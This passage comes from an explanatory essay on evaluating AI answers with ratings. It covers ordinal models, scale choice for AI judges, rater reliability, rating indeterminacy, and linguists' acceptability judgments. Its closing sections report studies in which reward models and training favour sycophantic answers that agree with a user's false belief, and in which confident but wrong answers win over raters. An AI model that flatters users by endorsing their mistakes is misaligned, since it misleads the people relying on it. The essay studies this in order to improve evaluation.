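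Pairwise comparisons wouldn't distinguish X from Y either. If raters always prefer the answer with the higher rating, X's excellent answers beat all of Y's answers, and X's unusable answers lose to all of them. Each system wins half of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal scores.

### Why the spread of quality matters

The threshold (or ordinal) models that can estimate raters' severity can also summarise the distribution without assuming equal steps between ratings. Liddell and Kruschke (2018) used such models in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* to show that averages can mislead when one group of ratings is more spread out than another.

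Suppose the thresholds are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and raters' impressions of each system's answers follow a bell curve:

| System | Average impression | Spread of impressions | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Q | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| R | 4.5 | 2 | 4.0 |
| S | 4.5 | 3 | 3.7 |

Comparing average ratings can lead to three kinds of error. P and S make equally good impressions on average, but their average ratings differ by 0.8. R makes a better impression than Q, but their average ratings are the same. S also makes a better impression than Q, but gets a lower average rating. These errors occur because an answer that far exceeds the threshold for a 5 still gets only a 5, so S's best answers can't make up for its worst ones.

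Collecting more ratings would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ratings of different kinds doesn't solve the problem either. They also found a reversal in real star ratings of 30 films, where one film had a significantly higher average than another but the model put them in the opposite order. So reversals do happen, but we can't estimate how common they are from a few striking pairs of films.

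The simplest ordinal models assume that every system has the same spread. Under that assumption, a better average impression always produces a higher average rating, so these models can't detect a reversal. A developer who is worried about reversals needs a model that lets the spread vary between systems.

The model's estimates also depend on the assumption that impressions follow a bell curve. For System X, which gets only 1s and 5s, the fit keeps improving as the spread grows without limit, and the estimated average impression becomes meaningless. Even when the model fits well, a system's estimated average depends partly on how far its best answers exceed the top threshold, which raters had no way to report. A developer who mainly wants to avoid bad answers may learn more from the share of 1s and 2s.

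### How much difference does it make in practice?

Most researchers still use methods that treat ratings as quantities. Liddell and Kruschke surveyed three psychology journals and found that every article analysing ordinal ratings used such methods. In a sample of 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso counted 71 uses of analysis of variance, which compares averages, and only ten of the ordinal models they recommend. They write that researchers widely agree that single ratings shouldn't be analysed as quantities, but still disagree about scores that combine several questions.

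Simpler methods, such as linear models, often do no harm. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of captions for deaf and hard of hearing viewers, quality ratings covered the whole range from 1 to 7, with little skew and few ratings at either end. Linear and ordinal models should give similar results on data like this. The viewers' ratings of how well they understood the videos were more of a concern, because up to 37% were at the top of the scale in some conditions. The researchers reran their main analyses with ordinal models as a check. Any developer could do the same, and the check is most likely to be needed for AI systems that already get mostly top ratings.

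An ordinal model doesn't help if the analyst has already treated the ratings as evenly spaced numbers. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared AI answers with therapists' answers by subtracting one rating from the other, then fitted an ordinal model to the differences, which ran from −4 to 4. Subtracting ratings treats a change from 4 to 5 as the same improvement as a change from 1 to 2. Fitting the model to the original ratings, with a term for whether an AI or a therapist wrote the answer, would avoid that assumption.

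### Rating stories and rating their authors

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that average ratings can favor the system that raters consider worse, even if raters see all the steps on the rating scale as equal. Suppose a rater judges quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to the next whole number. One system's answers all have a quality of 3.0 and get a 3. Half of another system's answers have a quality of 2.1 and get a 3, and the other half have a quality of 3.1 and get a 4. The second system has a lower average quality (2.6 versus 3.0) but a higher average rating (3.5 versus 3.0).

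This can happen only if the true averages are less than a point apart. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reply that such small gaps are common, because most new systems are small improvements on old ones. But the example also requires that one system's answers fall just above the rounding points. If both systems' answers vary smoothly in quality, rounding adds about half a point to each average, and the order usually stays the same.

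Their other objection applies to comparisons as well as ratings. One system might win more than half of the comparisons, but people might still prefer the other because the first occasionally fails catastrophically. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think the rater should decide how to weigh ordinary successes against rare disasters. In their method, each rater reads several outputs from both systems and answers a question such as "What is the percentage chance that system X is a better writer than system Y?" The researcher then averages the percentages.

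They tested this with 90 crowdworkers, who each read stories for five prompts. Four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and a human had each written a story for every prompt. The researchers expected people to prefer each model to the next smaller one, and the human to the smallest model. Earlier research had found that people couldn't tell the largest model's stories from human ones, so they expected no preference there:

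| Comparison | Expected result | Average chance that the first is better | Difference in average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and smallest model | Human better | 58% | 0.82 |
| Second smallest and smallest | Second smallest better | 69% | 0.64 |
| Second largest and second smallest | Second largest better | 63% | 0.32, not significant |
| Largest and second largest | Largest better | 58% | 0.24, not significant |
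| Human and largest model | No preference | 54%, not significant | −0.39 |

By their count, the percentages matched all five expectations and the ratings matched only two, but this understates how well the ratings did. The average ratings put all four models in the expected order, though two of the gaps were too small to be significant. Only one result conflicted with expectations: people rated the largest model's stories above the human ones. That result passed only a lenient test of significance, as did the 58% for the human against the smallest model. Also, people who can't tell two authors apart don't necessarily like their stories equally.

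Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say the ratings can't have failed for lack of data, because their tests had almost full power to detect differences of the observed size. That is hard to reconcile with the two non-significant results, since tests with so much power would normally have found those differences significant. Asking about whole systems is a sensible addition to an evaluation, particularly when a system has rare but serious failures. But five stories won't reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand answers, and the percentages don't show how much better a system is.

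### Which scale should an AI judge use?

Developers often have another AI model rate the answers. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026) found 679 papers on generated text that used AI judges, and only 254 of them explicitly compared the judges' ratings with human ones. Where researchers compared them, median correlations for fluency and coherence were about 0.4 or lower.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the rating scale affects how closely AI judges agree with people. Twelve graduate students and six AI models rated the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks and included summaries, answers to open-ended questions, and sentences to check for toxicity. The students rated the items on each scale in sessions about a week apart. Everyone could use fractions, so raters could make equally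 fine distinctions on all three scales.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. It drops if the raters disagree about which items are better, and also if one set is consistently higher than the other:

| Scale | Reliability of the 12-person average | Reliability of the six-model average | Agreement between the two averages | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
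|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement between people and models was highest on the scale from 0 to 5 (0.853), slightly lower on 0 to 100 (0.840), and lowest on 0 to 10. With 150 items, the difference between the first two is too small to matter. The 0 to 10 scale was further behind, but not in every test. On MT-Bench, the benchmark of open-ended questions, it did best, with 0.570 against 0.517 for 0 to 5 and 0.470 for 0 to 100. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with two of the models at four settings of randomness, 0 to 10 beat 0 to 100 in three of the eight cases. A developer could reasonably start with 0 to 5, but has little reason to expect a large improvement from it.

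The type of item mattered much more than the scale. On the scale from 0 to 5, agreement was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing but only 0.517 for the open-ended answers, which are closer to what people ask AI assistants. The average gap was smaller for the open-ended answers, at 8.5% of the scale compared with 10.2%, which can happen when most answers get similar scores. A judge that gave every answer a 4 might always be close to the human average, but its scores couldn't show which system is better.

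### What twelve raters show about one

A reliability of 0.957 might suggest that people largely agree about the items. But the figure describes the average of twelve people, and averaging removes most of their individual errors. If $R$ is the reliability of an average of $k$ raters, the reliability of one rater is

$$r = \frac{R}{k - (k-1)R}$$

With $R = 0.957$ for the average of $k = 12$ people, the reliability $r$ of one person's scores is about 0.65. About 35% of the variation in a typical person's scores therefore comes from that person's severity, preferences and lapses, compared with about 4% for the average of twelve. For the open-ended answers, the twelve-person average had a reliability of 0.899, which implies only 0.43 for one person, and the six-model average had a reliability of 0.632, which implies 0.22 for one model.

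A developer who has one rater per answer therefore can't cite the twelve-person figure as evidence that the ratings are reliable. The same applies to a developer who replaces a panel of AI judges with a single one. A single AI judge can also give the same response different ratings. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), AI judges rated each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent one.

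One rater per answer can still be enough to compare two systems, because each system's average pools many answers. Suppose the developer can collect 1,200 ratings of a system, and one rater has a reliability of 0.65. If 12 people rate each of 100 answers, the standard error of the system's average is about 0.10, measured in standard deviations of answer quality. If one person rates each of 1,200 answers, it is about 0.04. The second plan is more precise because it samples more answers, provided that the developer assigns many raters at random. But it gives a poor score for each answer and doesn't show whether people disagree about it.

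### When several ratings are reasonable

Ratings can vary without error because a rater may think either a 3 or a 4 is fair for an answer, but the form accepts only one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They argue that it can lead developers to choose the wrong AI judge, because people and models may have different habits when they have to pick one of several reasonable ratings.

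Suppose a developer wants to hide any reply that a user could reasonably consider toxic. A reply like "Nice work, genius" could be sincere or sarcastic. Of 100 replies, people consider 20 clearly toxic, 40 clearly harmless and 40 ambiguous. When they have to choose, they call the ambiguous ones harmless. Judge 1 sorts the replies into the same three groups but calls the ambiguous ones toxic when it has to choose. Judge 2 recognises no ambiguity, considers all 40 ambiguous replies harmless, and misses five of the clearly toxic ones.

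| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when everyone must choose one answer | 60% | 95% |
| Agreement when everyone marks all reasonable answers | 100% | 55% |
| Replies it would hide, out of the 60 that could be toxic | 60 | 15 |

The developer would choose Judge 2 based on the single answers, and the filter would miss three-quarters of the replies it was supposed to hide.

Guerdan and colleagues tested this with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial AI models. Each model gave a single rating and also marked every reasonable rating. The relationship between the two answers varied widely. When judging whether summaries were fluent, for instance, models that chose the negative rating also marked the positive one as reasonable between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model.

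Judges selected for their agreement with people's single ratings performed as much as 31% worse than judges selected for their agreement with all reasonable ratings. For the fluency of summaries, one measure based on single ratings favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet most accurately estimated how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

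The main weakness of these results is that the datasets contained only single human ratings, not all the ratings people found reasonable. The researchers therefore tried a range of assumptions about which other ratings people would have accepted. In the fluency example, they assumed that people found only one rating reasonable, so the problem came entirely from the models' habits. The experiments show that the choice of judge can change under plausible assumptions, but finding out how often it does would require asking people which ratings they find reasonable.

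In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items worked almost as well as collecting both for the whole dataset. They also recommend removing ambiguity where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters exactly when to use it. Their method works only for separate categories, not for scores from 0 to 100.

The same uncertainty can affect a comparison between systems. System Y got a 3 for 80% of its answers and a 4 for 20%, so 20% were "good" or better, compared with 50% for System X. If raters would have considered a 4 equally reasonable for half of Y's 3s, Y's share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on which of the two ratings they usually choose. Y could then come out ahead of X even if raters' opinions of the answers stayed the same. A developer who has asked raters for every rating they consider reasonable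 can report that range alongside the single percentage.

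## Whether acceptability ratings track the quality of an answer

Calibration makes raters' judgments easier to compare, but it doesn't show that they are judging the right thing. This is less of a problem for linguists, because speakers' judgments are part of what makes a sentence acceptable. In the nineteenth century, some English writers condemned "the house is being built" and preferred "the house is building", but other speakers kept using the new form, and it is now ordinary English. Today's speakers couldn't all turn out to be mistaken about it. But if everyone came to accept 409 as the answer to 17 × 24, they would all be wrong, because the answer is 408.

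Speakers' judgments are only part of the norm, because a speaker can be tired, misread a sentence or lose count of its verbs, as with the patient and the nurse. We correct such a mistake by letting speakers read the sentence again, with more time or a clearer explanation, whereas we correct 409 with a calculation that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. This difference remains whether grammar is graded or categorical.

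### Which qualities depend on people's judgments?

A defender of the comparison with linguistics can reply that people ask AI systems for much more than arithmetic, such as a condolence letter that sounds warm or an explanation that a ten-year-old can follow. Warmth has no answer key, so asking people is the obvious way to measure it.

Some raters of AI output already make judgments very close to the ones linguists collect. Under the instructions in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), a paper on training models for languages with fewer resources, raters ignore accuracy and relevance. They compare the number and seriousness of fluency problems in each answer, then choose the more fluent answer or call the two equal. Competent speakers of the language are the right people to make this comparison.

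Other qualities depend on people's judgments to a lesser degree:

| Quality | What settles the matter | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct arithmetic or working code | The calculation, or what the program does | An automatic checker |
| Accurate history or medicine | Evidence outside the conversation | Someone who consults reliable sources |
| Helpful advice | The user's aims, and what happens when they follow the advice | An expert beforehand and the user afterwards |
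| Clarity | Whether the intended readers understand | Questions about the content |
| Tone and natural wording | How the text comes across to the intended readers | Ratings from those readers |

Clarity and helpfulness resemble acceptability less than they first appear to. Someone can find an explanation clear and still misunderstand it, or be pleased with laundry advice and then shrink a jumper by following it. A rater also has to guess what would help the user, who may be a very different person.

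Most answers combine several of these qualities. If a user asks an AI system to fix a program and explain the change, a developer can run tests on the code and have people rate the explanation. The tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include, so code that passes them may still fail on others. But unlike ratings, test results can't be affected by how confident the explanation sounds.

### Whose preferences count?

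Even for wording, the developer has to ask the right people. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated why AI models use words such as "delve" and "intricate" so often. They had the base model of Meta's Llama 3.2 and a version trained further, partly on human preferences, continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The base model used the adjective "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the further-trained version used it 51.4 times.

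To find out whether raters like such words, the researchers made 30 pairs of abstracts. Both abstracts in a pair had the same topic and about the same length, but one contained more of the words that had become frequent after the further training. The researchers removed any abstract with the most notorious examples, including "delve". They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. After the researchers excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, 4,039 choices remained. Participants chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

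The researchers call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats all the choices as independent, even though each person made up to 20. A second analysis, which accounts for people and pairs that appear more than once, also puts the preference at 52.4%. The researchers report that this differs significantly from zero, but an even split would be 50%. Their numbers imply a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 56%, so the result is suggestive at best. When the wordier abstract in a pair contained "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because they noticed the word. The researchers found that pattern afterwards and want more data before relying on it.

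If the preference is real, it isn't a mistake in the way 409 is. Juzek and Ward point out that raters may like words that annoy the people who later use the system, so the developer has to decide whose taste the model should follow. The raters' age or variety of English could explain the difference. Alternatively, raters who skim an unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality, and their choices would then be weak evidence of which words they enjoy reading. A developer could check by having intended users read the same pairs at their own pace.

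### How often ordinary speakers agree with linguists

Linguists have tested whether other speakers share their published judgments. For *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample* (2013), Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida compiled the sentence pairs from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* that Langsford and colleagues later used. They tested 296 types of sentence on 936 people, using magnitude estimation, a seven-point scale or forced choice. They estimated that the people agreed with the linguists on 95% of the pairs, with a margin of error of 5 to 6 percentage points. The figure ranged from 85% to 99% depending on the task and the statistical test. A 2016 replication, which FORRT's atlas of replication studies records as successful, found that the differences between the sentences in a pair ranged from very large to small or nonexistent.

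People's ratings match linguists' judgments less closely when people judge sentences individually. In *The Syntactic Acceptability Dataset (Preview)*, Juzek (2025) collected an average of more than 30 ratings for each of 1,000 sentences, half from textbooks and half from *Linguistic Inquiry*. He counted a sentence as acceptable if its average rating was in the upper half of a seven-point scale. By this measure, people agreed with the linguists on 83.3% of the sentences. They accepted 89.3% of the sentences that linguists considered grammatical, but rejected only 69.6% of the ungrammatical ones.

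Juzek and Häussler (2020), in *Data convergence in syntactic theory and the role of sentence pairs*, had 111 people rate 100 unpaired sentences, half of them starred:

| Comparison with linguists' judgments | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence is better? (Sprouse and colleagues) | About 150 pairs | 95% |
| Is this sentence acceptable? (Sprouse and colleagues) | 285 sentences from the same pairs | About 90% |
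| Is this sentence acceptable? (Juzek) | 1,000 sentences | 83.3% |
| Is this sentence acceptable? (Juzek and Häussler) | 100 sentences | 80%, or 85% after converting to z-scores |

One of Juzek's examples shows how the two questions can give different results. A linguist had starred "John perfectly rolled the ball", but people rated it 6.22 out of 7 on average. If they gave "John rolled the ball perfectly" a 6.8, they would agree with the linguist about which sentence is better, but not about whether the starred one is acceptable.

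Agreement on a pair is also easier to achieve. In Sprouse and colleagues' experiments, roughly 100 people judged each pair in each task. At that sample size, a majority of just over 60% is statistically significant, so a pair could count as a match even if nearly 40% of the choices went against the linguist. Juzek and Häussler therefore consider the direction of a preference a weak test. They argue that linguists also need to compare sentences across pairs and across papers, and that many published examples are not part of a pair.

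The drop from 95% to about 80% reflects a change of sentences as well as a change of question. The first two rows of the table are easier to compare because they use nearly the same sentences, although the 95% comes from the forced-choice task and the 90% from the two rating tasks, which different people did. When Sprouse and colleagues used those ratings to compare the two sentences in each pair, a standard significance test gave agreement of 92 to 93%, so the change of question by itself made only a small difference on these sentences. They obtained the 90% by placing a dividing line wherever it best separated the sentences that linguists had starred from those they had left unmarked. Even then, about one sentence in ten ended up on the wrong side. They warn that some of these mismatches may arise because linguists in different papers draw the line in different places.

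The percentages also have different baselines. Someone who tossed a coin would agree with the linguists on half of the pairs. In Juzek's dataset, 69.4% of the sentences are grammatical, so someone who accepted every sentence would agree that often. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and his 83.3% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.60. Juzek and Häussler report a lower kappa of 0.457, but they calculated it from individual ratings, which are noisier than averages.

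These figures don't show who is right when linguists and other speakers disagree. One linguist had accepted "There is likely to appear a man" and starred "There is likely a man to appear", but people preferred the starred sentence in all three tasks. The linguist's theory may have influenced the published judgment, or people without training may have misread the sentences. Sprouse and colleagues add that even agreement doesn't prove a judgment correct, because both groups could have made the same mistake. They suggest varying each possible cause in further experiments, but doing this for every sentence would take a lot of work. A disagreement between raters and experts about whether a program works is easier to settle, because the developer can run it.

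### From pairs of sentences to pairs of answers

The sentence studies suggest that people agree with experts slightly more often when they compare two items than when they judge whether one item is good enough. This modestly favours using comparisons to train a reward model, but a developer who wants to catch pairs in which both answers are bad, like the two laundry answers, still needs to check whether each answer is good enough.

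AI developers can't assume that their own comparisons will be right 95% of the time. The paired sentences were as similar as possible, so most influences on acceptability affected both equally. Two AI answers to the same prompt may differ in length, tone, detail and accuracy, and a rater who prefers the longer answer may not notice that the shorter one is correct.

Controlled pairs of answers can show how much confident wording affects raters' choices. In one pair, the answers could be identical except that one names Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other names Sydney. In a second pair, the Canberra answer could begin "I'm not certain, but I think", while the Sydney answer sounds completely sure. If raters choose Canberra in the first pair and Sydney in the second, the confident wording mattered more to them than accuracy.

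### A sentence that sounds fine and means nothing

Wording can mislead people even when they need no outside knowledge to spot the problem. Many English speakers at first accept the sentence "More people have been to Berlin than I have". But "more people" has to be compared with another number of people, as in "More people have been to Berlin than to Hamburg", and "than I have" doesn't give one. Linguists call this a comparative illusion. Ratings of such sentences vary a great deal between experiments, so the illusion doesn't work on everyone.

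When Danish speakers explained what a similar sentence about Paris meant, about 29% thought that some people had been there but the speaker hadn't, and 21% thought that the speaker wasn't the only person who had been. Another 16% thought that others had been there more often, and only 8% said that the sentence made no sense. In another Danish experiment, people chose the meaning of such a sentence from a list that included "It does not make sense", and 63% chose that option. People were much more likely to notice the problem when the question offered it as a possible answer.

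A fluent explanation from an AI system might mislead raters in a similar way, particularly if each sentence is plausible but the conclusion doesn't follow. Asking raters "Is this clear?" may not reveal the problem, so a developer could ask them to restate the main argument or predict what any suggested code will do. If they all restate the argument differently, the explanation probably isn't clear, however highly they rate it.

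People can discover what is wrong with the Berlin sentence by thinking carefully about it, but to recognize an invented date or a false medical claim, they need to know the facts or be able to look them up.

### Confidence and accuracy

Raters of AI answers often lack both the knowledge and the time to check every claim, so they may rely on how confident an answer sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using language models that are now long out of date. One group of crowdworkers marked specific errors in the models' output, and another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

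Hosking and colleagues then told the models to sound either authoritative or uncertain. They checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error and compared the results with the crowdworkers' judgments. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answers were assertive. They also reported more errors in the uncertain answers than in the models' normal ones, although the researchers counted fewer. The researchers suggest that the uncertain answers were shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

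Across all the answers, assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. This alone doesn't show that confidence raises the scores, since better answers may also sound more confident. The missed errors are stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately varied the tone. However, they did their own checking for errors and knew what they were testing.

Asking about accuracy separately doesn't completely solve the problem. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also tended to mark it as factually wrong, despite instructions to judge accuracy separately. Their poor overall impression of the answer seems to have affected their accuracy ratings.

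*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern beyond English. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people received advice from either a human or an AI system. They rated the AI advisers as more persuasive, likeable and reliable. Advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but this advantage was clearest for the human ones. The AI systems' messages were about four times as long, so length may explain some of the difference. Paid raters might also be more critical than people taking advice.

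Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) looked for this preference in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. This is indirect evidence about raters, because a reward model can also score a false answer highly when it fails to detect the error.

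### Why calibration leaves shared errors in place

Suppose a hesitant answer deserves a 5 for accuracy, and a confident answer with a factual error deserves a 4. If every rater adds 2 points for confidence, a typical rater will give them 5 and 6. A harsh rater, who scores everything a point lower, will give them 4 and 5. The developer detects the harshness from anchor items and adds a point to that rater's scores, which become 5 and 6. The two raters' scores now match, but both raters still prefer the answer with the error.

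In symbols, rater $i$'s score for answer $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = q_j + b_i + c\,a_j + e_{ij}$$

where $q_j$ is the answer's accuracy, $b_i$ is the rater's leniency, $a_j$ is how confident the answer sounds, $c$ is the bonus that all raters give for confidence, and $e_{ij}$ is random error. Rater calibration removes $b_i$, and averaging over many raters shrinks $e_{ij}$. The term $c\,a_j$ is the same for everyone, so neither step affects it. Anchors don't help if their typical ratings come from a panel that gives the same bonus. They could reveal it if the developer set their values by checking the facts.

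A well-calibrated label can also favor the worse answer. If 90% of second raters confirm that a confident but wrong answer is "much better", the label accurately predicts what other raters will say, but the answer is still wrong. Adding raters doesn't help when most of them make the same mistake. If each rater independently has an 80% chance of choosing the wrong answer, a majority of five will choose it 94% of the time, and a majority of 25 more than 99.9% of the time. Asking the same raters again can expose those who have no real opinion, but it won't reveal a mistake that a rater makes both times.

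Some errors that raters share might come from their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that prolonged stress could change which answers raters prefer, but they have no data yet. The effects of random good and bad days tend to average out across raters, but conditions that push most raters in the same direction will shift the average, even when every rater works independently.

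Raters whose errors are correlated also provide less information than their number suggests. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is $\rho$, the average of $n$ raters is only as precise as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent raters. With a correlation of 0.3, twelve raters are worth 2.8 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies this concern to panels of AI judges.

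Training can turn a small shared preference into a large change in behaviour. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and favour agreement on average, the reward model will favour it too, even with unlimited data. Suppose a language model agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers, and the reward model scores every such answer slightly above every correction. If the developer generates four answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will agree with the user 76% of the time. With 16 answers, that rises to 99.7%. These figures don't depend on the size of the gap in scores, so changing raters' labels from "much better" to "slightly better" wouldn't help.

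The researchers saw the same pattern in their experiment. Choosing from more answers made agreement with the false belief more common on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less common on the others.

One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief. To do that, the developer has to know that the belief is false and recognise when an answer endorses it, even if only by implication. The ratings don't show whether the belief is false, so the developer has to find out from another source, such as a reference work, an expert or a test.

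Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person may hold the false belief. Having someone else judge them might therefore help, but not if most people share the misconception.
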